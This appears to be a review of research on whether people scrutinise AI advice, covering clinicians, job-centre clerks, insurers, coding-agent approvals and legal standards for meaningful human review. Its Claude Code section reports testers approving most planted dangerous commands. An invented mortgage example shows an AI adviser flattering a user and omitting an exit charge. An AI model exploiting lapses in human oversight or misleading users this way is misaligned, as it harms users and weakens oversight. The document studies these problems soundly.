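The framework has two limits that matter for medicine. It assumes that the final answer is either the person's own or the AI's, but a doctor who hears a second opinion may settle on a third diagnosis. A high discrimination loss also doesn't show whether people misjudge the AI's ability or their own.

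### Wrong advice in mammography

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes the best-known experiment on doctors and wrong AI advice, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

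| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but it more than doubled the share of correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong. Still, even the very experienced ones got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

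These figures compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, rather than to readings made with no suggestion. The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the help they got from right advice, and the harm alone was probably smaller. The system's early perfect record may also have made the radiologists trust it more than they would trust a product they had used for months.

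*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without advice. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but this must refer to the odds, since a probability already above 10% can't rise tenfold. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

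### Language models as advisers to doctors

Language models can give reasons for their advice, which might help doctors notice mistakes or might make the mistakes more convincing. Early trials mostly tested whether access to a model helped at all. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning when physicians had GPT-4. In their 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they got the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. However, they didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

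Qazi, Ali and colleagues looked more directly at wrong advice in a randomised trial with ChatGPT-4o. They set out the plan for the trial in *Trust or Verify?* (2025). All the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. The trial compared erroneous advice with error-free advice, according to the preprint about it, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

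AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports the results. Each physician worked through six cases. One group got error-free advice on all six, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The difference is 11.6 percentage points, but the newsletter gives it as 14, which may be a statistically adjusted figure.

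The newsletter attributes the reduction to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show that the physicians would have done better without it. It does show how much errors in the advice reduced accuracy. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 23 points. A newsletter is a weak source for these figures, but the finding fits the mammography study. AI training and the freedom to ignore the model evidently didn't fully protect these physicians from its errors.

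### Whether explanations help doctors reject wrong advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomised 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI, one saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, one saw GPT-4's list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw a GPT-4 diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

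Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly helped. It raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The single diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but both differences could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues' results on wrong advice don't really support their conclusion that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. Radiologists ended up with the model's wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases when they saw its reasoning, and in 25% to 31% when they saw a single diagnosis. The reasoning group also received better advice, as GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. Better advice may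 therefore explain much of the gain.

The list of five diagnoses produced the most agreement with wrong advice. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% of cases if the explanation was correct and 80% if the explanation was also wrong. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives seems likely to encourage comparison. Perhaps radiologists treated the top item as the answer, much as some doctors in recorded consultations list options before recommending one. But the top item was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases, compared with 4 for step-by-step reasoning, so the groups did not see the same errors.

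The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, so following wrong advice is not limited to beginners. However, they did not give a diagnosis before seeing the model's advice, so some of those who gave its wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake without it.

### Citations that make advice convincing

In August 2026, an experiment with dermatologists recorded their answers before they saw the AI's advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, three of them still in training, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

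The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across the 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its advice in 64.3% of cases. They kept their own right answer in 64.6% of the cases where CORA was wrong. The two rates add up to 129%, so the physicians could somewhat tell right advice from wrong, better than Reader B but much less well than Reader A.

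No group answered twice without advice, but the published counts suggest that a second look at the question didn't explain any of the improvement. In all 110 cases where a physician changed a wrong answer to the right one, CORA had the right answer. In the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, no physician found the right answer on reconsidering.

Citations had a strong connection with what physicians did:

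| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a physician thought a source supported CORA's answer, the two rates added up to 112%, not far above the 100% expected from someone who can't tell right advice from wrong. In those cases, physicians mostly followed CORA whether or not it was right. Following it was still reasonable on average, because CORA was right in 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and in 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

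Chanda and colleagues didn't randomise the citations. Physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more willing to see support for it in the source, so CORA's answer, rather than the citation, may have led them to change their own. Showing some physicians a wrong answer with a plausible citation, and others the same answer without one, would separate these explanations. The figures on wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

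### What people report about their trust

Raees and Papangelis conclude in their review that self-reports, such as ratings of trust, confidence, usefulness and mental effort, don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of the 22 experiments they reviewed collected self-reports. Asking people how much they trust an AI would be much easier than recording two answers for every question, but someone may trust a system a great deal because it usually agrees with them, without ever checking whether it is right. Someone else may distrust it but use it because they have no time to do anything else.

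Ibrahim and colleagues similarly distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude that affects whether people intend to rely on a system, but whether they do also depends on factors such as their workload and the risks involved. They describe the relationship between trust and reliance as nonlinear, so a rise in a trust rating doesn't imply a proportional rise in reliance. Neither paper combines the correlations from separate experiments, so it is hard to say how weak the relationship is on average.

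People seem to notice when advice has changed their minds. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. The students whose accuracy fell apparently knew the AI had influenced them, but not that it had misled them. Asking people "How much did the AI affect your decision?" could therefore detect influence without showing whether it was good or bad.

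A person's judgement about one piece of advice can predict whether they follow it much better than their general attitude can. In the CORA experiment, physicians' ratings of the citations were closely related to whether they followed the answer, but the ratings predicted this for both right and wrong answers.

A high rating doesn't show that the advice was good, and the same is true of questionnaires that patients fill in after a consultation. In these experiments, though, researchers can at least compare each rating with whether the participant changed their answer.

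### What the first answer changes

Asking people for a first answer makes them think about the question before they see the advice, which they may not do in ordinary use, so the experiment may make them look more independent than they usually are. They may also stick to an answer they have already written down, even when the advice is better.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this with predictions of whether a defendant would be arrested again. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation alongside the defendant's profile, while others made their own prediction first and then revised it. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues later reanalyzed the data and found that participants who answered first had a reliance level closer to the ideal. Those participants also had a slightly higher discrimination loss, so they were no better at choosing when to follow the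 AI.

Twenty of the 22 experiments in the 2026 review recorded people's answers before showing them the advice in at least part of the research. Without a first answer, researchers can still randomise some people to get no advice, as Spitzer and colleagues did. That gives a fair estimate of how much advice changes the average answer, but it doesn't show which individuals changed their minds. Records of everyday use often lack both a first answer and a comparison group, which makes override rates hard to interpret.

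The participants and tasks also limit what these experiments can show. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants were novices, often online workers judging things they had no stake in. Seven experiments used a simulated AI. Studies of doctors have more suitable participants, but most give them a finished written case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which suggestions appeared while physicians were still questioning the patient. Advice at that stage could affect which questions a physician asks, and there may be no separate first answer to compare with the last.

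The error rate also matters. The advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and for half of the cases in one arm of the ChatGPT trial. A clinician whose system is wrong once in 200 cases may have much less practice at noticing errors, or may check less often. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to be harder to detect in more capable systems, because the output of those systems is more convincing. If so, the results with GPT-4 and similar models could understate how often people would follow a newer system's rare errors.

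Conversations with a chatbot are also harder to score than a single diagnosis. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between two options who accepts the model's argument but not its recommendation. It isn't obvious whether that person relied on the model. Over a long conversation, the model may influence how the person understands the problem before it recommends anything.

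Nearly all the measures of appropriate reliance also need a known right answer. A researcher can count how often a radiologist keeps a correct diagnosis despite wrong advice, but can't do the same for a woman deciding between a knee replacement and an exercise programme, because the better choice depends on what she values. The weight of advice could still show how far a recommendation moved her. But if she rated her leaning towards surgery at 40 out of 100 before the advice and 70 afterwards, the result would be the same whether she moved because she weighed the pain relief against the risks or because the AI sounded sure.

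## Records of AI advice in everyday use

Organisations that give people AI advice often record how those people use it. The simplest measure in these records is the override rate, the share of cases in which someone rejects or changes the advice. Unlike most experiments, the records cover real decisions that people make in their usual work. But they often lack a comparison group or the person's answer before seeing the advice, and they seldom show whether the advice was right. A low override rate can therefore mean that the advice is good or that nobody scrutinises it, and a high one can mean that people judge the advice carefully or dismiss it out of habit.

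### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship. In 2025 it gave half of its clinicians AI Consult, a program that uses GPT-4o to check each part of the notes as the clinician completes it and shows a green, yellow or red result. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but doesn't have to change the decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers work for Penda.

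Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the program's last response on some part of the visit was still red. The program also ran invisibly for the other half of the clinicians, so the researchers could count how many of those clinicians' visits would have ended in red.

| Share of visits | Clinicians who saw the warnings | Clinicians who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| First response red, start of study | 45% | 45–50% |
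| First response red, end of study | 35% | 45–50% |
| Left in red, start of study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, after coaching | 20% | 40% |

At the start, the program's warnings changed very little. More than 60% of visits ended without a red warning, but the figure was about the same for clinicians who never saw a warning, so it is not evidence that clinicians were mostly heeding the program.

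Korom and colleagues note that clinicians who end a visit with a red warning still showing may not have seen it, may not have read it, or may have decided against it. Researchers who watched them at work found that the advice often came late because the system was slow. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after sending the patient to collect medication, when it was awkward to change the plan. One clinician, who may have been right to ignore the warnings, complained of getting them for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything up.

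Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found a clinically meaningful diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last response on diagnosis was red, compared with 21% where it was green. So the warnings were informative, but reviewers considered the diagnosis acceptable in more than half of the visits left in red. These figures are rough, because two physicians reviewing the same notes agreed only modestly on whether there was an error.

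After the first month, Penda coached the clinicians and told each of them how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate then fell to 20%. Clinicians may have taken the warnings more seriously, or they may have learned what to write to clear them, since the warnings are based only on the notes. The physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the program, which suggests that care itself improved, but they also had only the notes to judge from.

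Clinicians' ratings would have been a poor measure of any of this. In the first two weeks, clinicians gave a thumbs up in about 87% of their ratings of individual responses, when the warnings were making almost no difference to how visits ended.

In a later randomised trial of the program in the same network, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) had experts review 1,000 individual responses that came with a red alert. The experts considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

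The override rate is therefore 23% counting only outright rejections and about 80% counting partial ones too. The experts judged the clinician's decision on the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Since clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232, the experts must also have faulted many decisions to follow it partly. A record that allows only "accepted" or "overridden" would not identify these partial decisions.

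The experts' verdict is the best evidence in either study that clinicians dismissed good advice too readily. Still, a clinician may have known something about the patient that wasn't in the record. It's also unclear how much following the advice would have helped. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the program and 2.0% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the adjusted estimate slightly favoured the program.

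Override rates also depend on how readily a system gives warnings. Penda's early version gave red warnings for so many missing details of the patient's history that the team relaxed the threshold. Hospital software that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations is well known for giving doctors so many irrelevant warnings that they learn to dismiss them routinely, including the occasional important one. Many overrides are sensible, because the doctor knows about the interaction and is already monitoring the patient for it, but the software records them the same way as careless ones.

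### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. People in the second profile had access to the widest range of services, and those in the third had access to very few. Clerks could change the profile the algorithm assigned, but according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

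The job centres don't seem to have thought the algorithm was right 99% of the time, although it may have been. AlgorithmWatch cites an official evaluation in which 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change. A job centre could dislike the scheme and still agree with most of the profiles, but AlgorithmWatch attributes the small number of changes to lack of time and fear of repercussions, not to agreement.

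The software also made it easier to accept a profile than to change one. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the system recorded every change and required the clerk to type in a justification. A busy clerk with mild doubts therefore had a good reason to leave the profile unchanged.

The low override rate may also understate how much influence the clerks had. They entered many of the answers that the algorithm used, so a clerk who thought someone belonged in the second profile could have chosen answers that led there. The log would then have shown no override, just as if the clerk had accepted the computer's profile without question.

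*How Context Matters* identifies four kinds of influence on how Polish clerks oversaw the algorithm: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. Earlier research had concentrated on people's cognitive limits. If the four influences matter as much as the study suggests, one can't infer from an override rate of 1% that the clerks trusted the algorithm. The same clerks might have changed many more profiles if the form had been simpler and their manager supportive.

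### Seconds per insurance denial

Review time is sometimes better evidence than an override rate, because nobody can read a medical file in a second. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that software at Cigna, an American health insurer, flagged claims for treatments that the company didn't consider acceptable for the listed diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that it took ten seconds to do 50.

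*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's Payer Issues, summarises a report that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. Opening each file for two minutes would have taken about 10,000 hours.

Cigna (2023) replied that the process involves no AI and that the software only matches the codes a physician submits with those Cigna's published policies allow. It said the process covers common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care. If the rule is that simple, a doctor may have nothing to add, and a quick signature does no harm when the codes are right.

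This explanation is about whether the denials were correct. It doesn't make the signature a medical judgement, and it doesn't help a patient whose doctor entered the wrong code or had an unusual reason for the test. The average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that doctors weren't considering individual patients, whatever one calls the software, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. ProPublica also says it is unclear how many claims the system approved and how many it sent to doctors for denial.

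Long review times are harder to interpret than short ones. In the first Penda study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the program and 13.0 without it. Korom and colleagues attribute the extra time to clinicians responding to the warnings. That probably explains much of the difference, but one clinician complained about how much documentation the program required, so some of the extra time may have been spent typing rather than considering the advice. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

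### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and by default it originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most of these permission requests by default. The company reported the data behind its own decision in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

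Users approved 97% of the requests, but most commands are routine, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. If one command in 200 were dangerous, someone who checked every command and rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.5%, and someone who never looked would approve 100%. The approval rate hardly distinguishes these two users, just as the rate of agreement with the AI did not distinguish the two readers.

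Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully than commands, since a plan contains many choices someone might want to change, and rejecting it may just be a way to ask for a revision.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out many decisions, because it covers only the actions for which the program asked permission. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or told the program to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

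The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

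This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%, because everyone faced a request they should have rejected. The exact rate may not apply to ordinary users. A destroyed file would not have harmed the testers, who worked in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but people would have to be several times as attentive to their own projects to raise 13.6% to a reassuring level.

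### Conversations with Claude

People who ask a chatbot for personal advice don't usually click "accept" or "reject", so researchers can't calculate an override rate and have to judge from the wording of the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs of disempowerment, such as the potential for a conversation to distort the user's view of reality. They classified each conversation as a whole, as observers of medical consultations do, but used an automated procedure designed to protect users' privacy.

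Severe potential for distorting reality was rare. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that showed it, or roughly one in 1,300. They also looked for "amplifying factors", which include users' vulnerability and their tendency to treat the AI as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Conversations with amplifying factors were more likely to show both potential disempowerment and "actualized" disempowerment, meaning there were signs that it had happened. Actualized disempowerment was less common than potential disempowerment.

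An average over all conversations can be misleading, just as an average OPTION score can be when it includes consultations with nothing to decide. About 40% of the conversations were in technical areas like software development, which carried minimal risk. Risk was concentrated in less common areas of Claude's use, so someone who mainly asks for advice in those areas faces more risk than the overall rate suggests.

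Small classification errors can also greatly distort rates this low. One in 1,300 is about 1,150 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the procedure wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those 1,150 would be false alarms. It could also miss real cases. And if the same procedure is used to rate both vulnerability and disempowerment from the same text, a user who sounds distressed may score higher on both, which would exaggerate the connection between them.

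A user can also sound as if he has handed a decision to the AI when he hasn't. Suppose a man asks Claude whether to leave his job, gets a firm recommendation to resign and types "you're right, I'll do it tonight". He may have let Claude decide, or he may have been weighing it with his wife for months and wanted one more opinion. He may also reconsider overnight and stay. The conversation ends when he stops typing, so the researchers would have to ask him how he decided and what he did.

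## How to test whether a person decided or only endorsed

No published instrument seems to score whether a person weighed an AI's advice or merely accepted it. Regulators' published criteria apply to people who review automated decisions about others. *MedConsultBench* scores how well an AI system shares a medical decision, but not what the person does with the advice. Experiments can calculate reliance rates only when the question has a right answer. Planted errors and randomised recommendations have published precedents, but the adapted checklist, repeated sessions and mismatched advice described below are new and unvalidated.

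### What the law asks of a human reviewer

Data protection law has different rules for decisions made by software alone, so organisations may have to prove that a person took part. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can specify cases that do or don't count. For the intelligence services, it requires only that a human being has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, so an official who clicks "accept" every time without reading would meet the standard.

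The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks for much more in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and take the relevant data into account. This applies to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough, and the organisation should record how the human was involved. The details may change. In August 2026, Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final guidance was still to come and that a statutory code was not expected to take effect until 2027.

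A record that a human clicked "reject" would not be enough to show that the human decided. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report by the UK regulator, the ICO, on its findings among employers that use automated recruitment tools, describes a manager who sees each candidate marked red, amber or green. She reads the green candidates' answers but only glances at the red candidates' answers before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated. If a recruiter weighs every candidate's score, answers and CV, the involvement is meaningful. Both processes would leave the same click in the log, so an employer would also need evidence of what the recruiter opened and considered.

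Employers' own accounts are weak evidence of whether a person decided. Most employers the ICO spoke to believed their managers were meaningfully involved, but the evidence it saw indicated that in practice the tools often made the decisions. This is a reason to be careful with the survey figures in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), where 84% of organisations that use AI report checking its outputs and 67% report significant checking.

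Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Under European guidelines, human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, turned this into questions for organisations in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The regulator asks, for instance, whether reviewers have information that the algorithm lacks and how they can overrule it. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. Evidence that reviewers regularly use such facts would be good proof of their involvement. The regulator says the document is not a checklist and does not score the answers.

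The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the Cash Online trade column *Der teuerste Satz des Jahres lautet*, the court held that an automatically calculated score can itself fall under Article 22 if a company bases its decision largely on it. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal. It would presumably have to show that other information sometimes changes the outcome, for example that applicants with the same low score get different answers for reasons recorded in the files. The column suggests checking how often people correct the system. A rate near zero is a reason to look closer, but override rates have the problems seen in the Polish job centres.

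In the biggest recent case, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. Cash Online reports that the process included no human check beforehand, so the case doesn't help distinguish a meaningful check from a token one.

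Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that human oversight of high-risk AI systems should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The most relevant evidence would therefore be that overseers notice harmful outputs and stop them, which is easier to test than whether someone gave a case real thought. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, after a July 2026 change that The National Law Review described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

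All of these rules were written for people who decide about somebody else, and they depend heavily on whether the reviewer has the power to disagree. A woman choosing her own mortgage or operation always has that power, but she may still accept advice without comparing it with anything. Testing whether she decided requires evidence about which alternatives she saw and whether her aims affected the result, which is closer to what OPTION-5 measures.

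### Scoring a session with an AI adviser

The five OPTION-5 items need little rewording for an AI adviser:

1. The adviser makes it clear that there is a choice, or agrees when the person says so.
2. It offers to help the person understand the options and think them over.
3. It compares the reasonable options, including doing nothing, with their benefits and drawbacks.
4. It asks what the person wants to achieve or avoid.
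5. It uses the answer in its recommendation and checks that it has understood correctly.

The marks and the total work as in the original.

In an invented example, a man has £200,000 left to repay on his mortgage over 25 years, and his current deal is about to end. He asks an AI adviser what to do. It replies that he needs to choose between two fixed-rate deals and that it will help him think about them. It explains that a two-year deal at 4.2% costs £1,078 a month and a five-year deal at 4.5% costs £1,112. The longer deal protects him if rates rise, and the shorter one lets him benefit sooner if they fall. The adviser then says, "I'd recommend the five-year deal. Does that sound right?"

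The man writes that he hopes to sell up in about two years and move to Portugal, where his mother lives. "That sounds like a lovely plan," the adviser replies, "and fixed payments will make it easier to save for. Shall I start the application?" He types, "Yes, let's do that." The adviser hasn't told him that leaving the five-year deal early costs 3% of the outstanding loan, which would be about £5,700 after two years.

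| Item | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the choice clear | 2 | Says that he needs to choose, but not why people choose differently |
| Offers help | 1 | Offers it once, in a short phrase |
| Compares the options | 1 | Gives the payments and an advantage of each, but omits the exit charge |
| Asks about aims | 1 | Asks only whether he agrees, but responds warmly when he mentions his plan |
| Uses his aims | 0 | Recommends the same deal after learning that he plans to move |

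The marks add up to 5, for a score of 25. If the adviser had responded to his plan by mentioning the £5,700, recommending the two-year deal instead and asking whether it had understood what he wanted, the third item might have risen to 2 and the last to 3, which would bring the score to 45.

Like the original, this scale covers only the adviser's conduct. The man did more than the score reflects, because he volunteered the fact that should have settled the matter. But he doesn't seem to have known about the charge, so he couldn't weigh it. A rater could separately note whether the person gave a reason for preferring one option, and ask them to say in their own words what they would give up by choosing it. According to MDedge, Peter Ubel, who studies how physicians make recommendations, similarly advises asking patients to think out loud about what they have read and to repeat in their own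 words what the doctor told them.

An AI adviser can easily learn the phrases that score well on such a checklist. Clinicians can learn them too, but a developer can make an adviser use all five in every session with almost no effort. Saying "There's a choice to make here, and I'd like to hear what matters to you" is weak evidence of shared decision-making if the recommendation is the same whatever the person answers.

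A researcher can repeat a session with an AI and change one detail, which is impossible with a surgeon who remembers the first conversation. In one version the man plans to move in two years, and in the other he plans to stay for ten. The researcher should run each version perhaps 20 times, because a language model's answers can vary between runs. If the adviser recommends the five-year deal in 19 of the 20 runs where he stays and 18 of the 20 where he moves, his plans made almost no difference, and the last item should score 0 even if the wording is attentive. This shows whether the adviser uses people's aims. Finding out whether people notice when it doesn't requires a separate test of their behaviour.

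### Planted errors when there is a right answer

When a decision has a right answer, a researcher can plant wrong advice among the real cases and count how often the reviewer rejects it. Researchers did something similar with mammograms, as did Anthropic with dangerous commands.

Even a small test can be informative if the result is bad enough. A reviewer who catches a share *p* of errors will miss 20 in a row with probability

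(1 − p)²⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. If a reviewer catches none of 20 planted errors, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true catch rate is below about 14%. (This is a one-sided limit, and the usual two-sided interval would extend to about 17%.)

Showing that a reviewer is good takes more cases. Someone who catches all 20 errors has a true catch rate above about 86%, so they could still miss one error in eight. To show a rate above 95%, the reviewer would have to catch 59 out of 59. Middling results are the least precise, since catching 10 of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 27% to 73%.

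These calculations assume that the errors are equally hard to spot and that missing one doesn't make the reviewer more likely to miss the next. The planted cases should resemble mistakes the system makes, because a test with twenty misplaced commas would show only whether the reviewer notices misplaced commas. Some cases should also contain a fact that the system did not take into account, like the dentist's appointment, because noticing such facts is one of the main reasons to have a human reviewer.

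The catch rate also needs to be compared with how often the reviewer rejects correct advice, because someone who rejects everything catches every error, and someone who rejects 5% of cases at random catches one in 20 errors on average without reading anything.

Testing a reviewer with planted errors takes many cases if the errors are to stay as rare as real ones. At one planted error per 50 cases, a reviewer has to work through 1,000 cases to encounter 20. An organisation could get a result sooner by giving ten reviewers two errors each, but it would learn the team's average and very little about any one reviewer.

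Planting errors is an ethical problem because a missed one could hurt someone. A hospital can't let a planted misdiagnosis reach a patient, so it would have to use closed cases or have software withdraw the error before anyone acts on it. The withdrawal has to be reliable, because a failure could cause the harm the review is supposed to prevent.

Reviewers may also resent a secret test. An organisation can tell them that it plants errors without telling them where. They will then probably look harder, which makes a one-off test a poor guide to their usual habits. But if the organisation keeps planting errors indefinitely, the extra attention becomes part of their usual work, and the catch rate is a fair measure of how well they usually review.

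A good catch rate wouldn't by itself satisfy the ICO's draft guidance, which asks for human involvement in each decision. But if a reviewer catches none of 20 clear errors, her signed records are weak evidence that she was involved in the other cases.

### Randomised recommendations when the choice depends on values

A researcher can randomise which option the adviser recommends, then see whether people's choices follow the recommendation or the values they stated earlier. Researchers can use this test for a choice between two reasonable mortgages or treatments, where they cannot plant a simple error.

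An early precedent is Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002), *The Role of Physicians’ Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, which gave people hypothetical treatment decisions and varied the physician's recommendation. The recommendations led people away from the treatment they would otherwise have preferred. The size of the effect might differ in a clinic, because following a doctor is easier when no real operation depends on it. But the experiment avoided the main weakness of the prostate cancer study, in which nobody controlled what the urologists recommended.

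To run the test with an AI adviser, a researcher could have 400 people read the same comparison of a two-year and a five-year mortgage, then answer questions about their plans and how much they mind uncertain payments. Suppose the answers of 200 people point towards the two-year deal and those of the other 200 towards the five-year deal. The AI then recommends the two-year deal to a randomly chosen half of each group and the five-year deal to the other half. The table shows an invented result.

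| Share who choose the two-year deal | Adviser recommends two years | Adviser recommends five years |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers favour two years | 90% | 40% |
| Earlier answers favour five years | 60% | 10% |

Changing the recommendation moves choices by 50 percentage points in both rows, while different values move them by 30 points in both columns, so these people's values mattered, but less than the recommendation did. With 100 people in each cell, the margin of error is about 6 points for the 90% and 10% figures and about 10 points for the other two. If everyone had followed only their earlier values, the top row would be 100% and the bottom row 0%. If everyone had simply endorsed the advice, the left column would be 100% and the right column 0%.

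People read the comparison first so that the recommendation adds no new facts about the deals. If the adviser recommended the five-year deal and also revealed that rates were likely to rise, a careful person might change her mind for a good reason. Even a bare recommendation carries some information, because it suggests that a well-informed adviser prefers that option, so thoughtless agreement doesn't account for all of the 50 points.

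The biggest weakness is that people's preferences may be unstable. If someone's answers would be different next week, a choice that contradicts them may have little to do with the adviser. A third group that gets no recommendation can help measure how often this happens. If 15% of that group choose against their earlier answers, a similar rate in the other groups isn't evidence of endorsement. People may also choose against their earlier answers because the questions missed something they care about.

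Asking about values first may also make people harder to sway, just as asking for a first answer can. To check, a researcher could ask only half the participants about their values and compare how strongly the recommendation affects each half.

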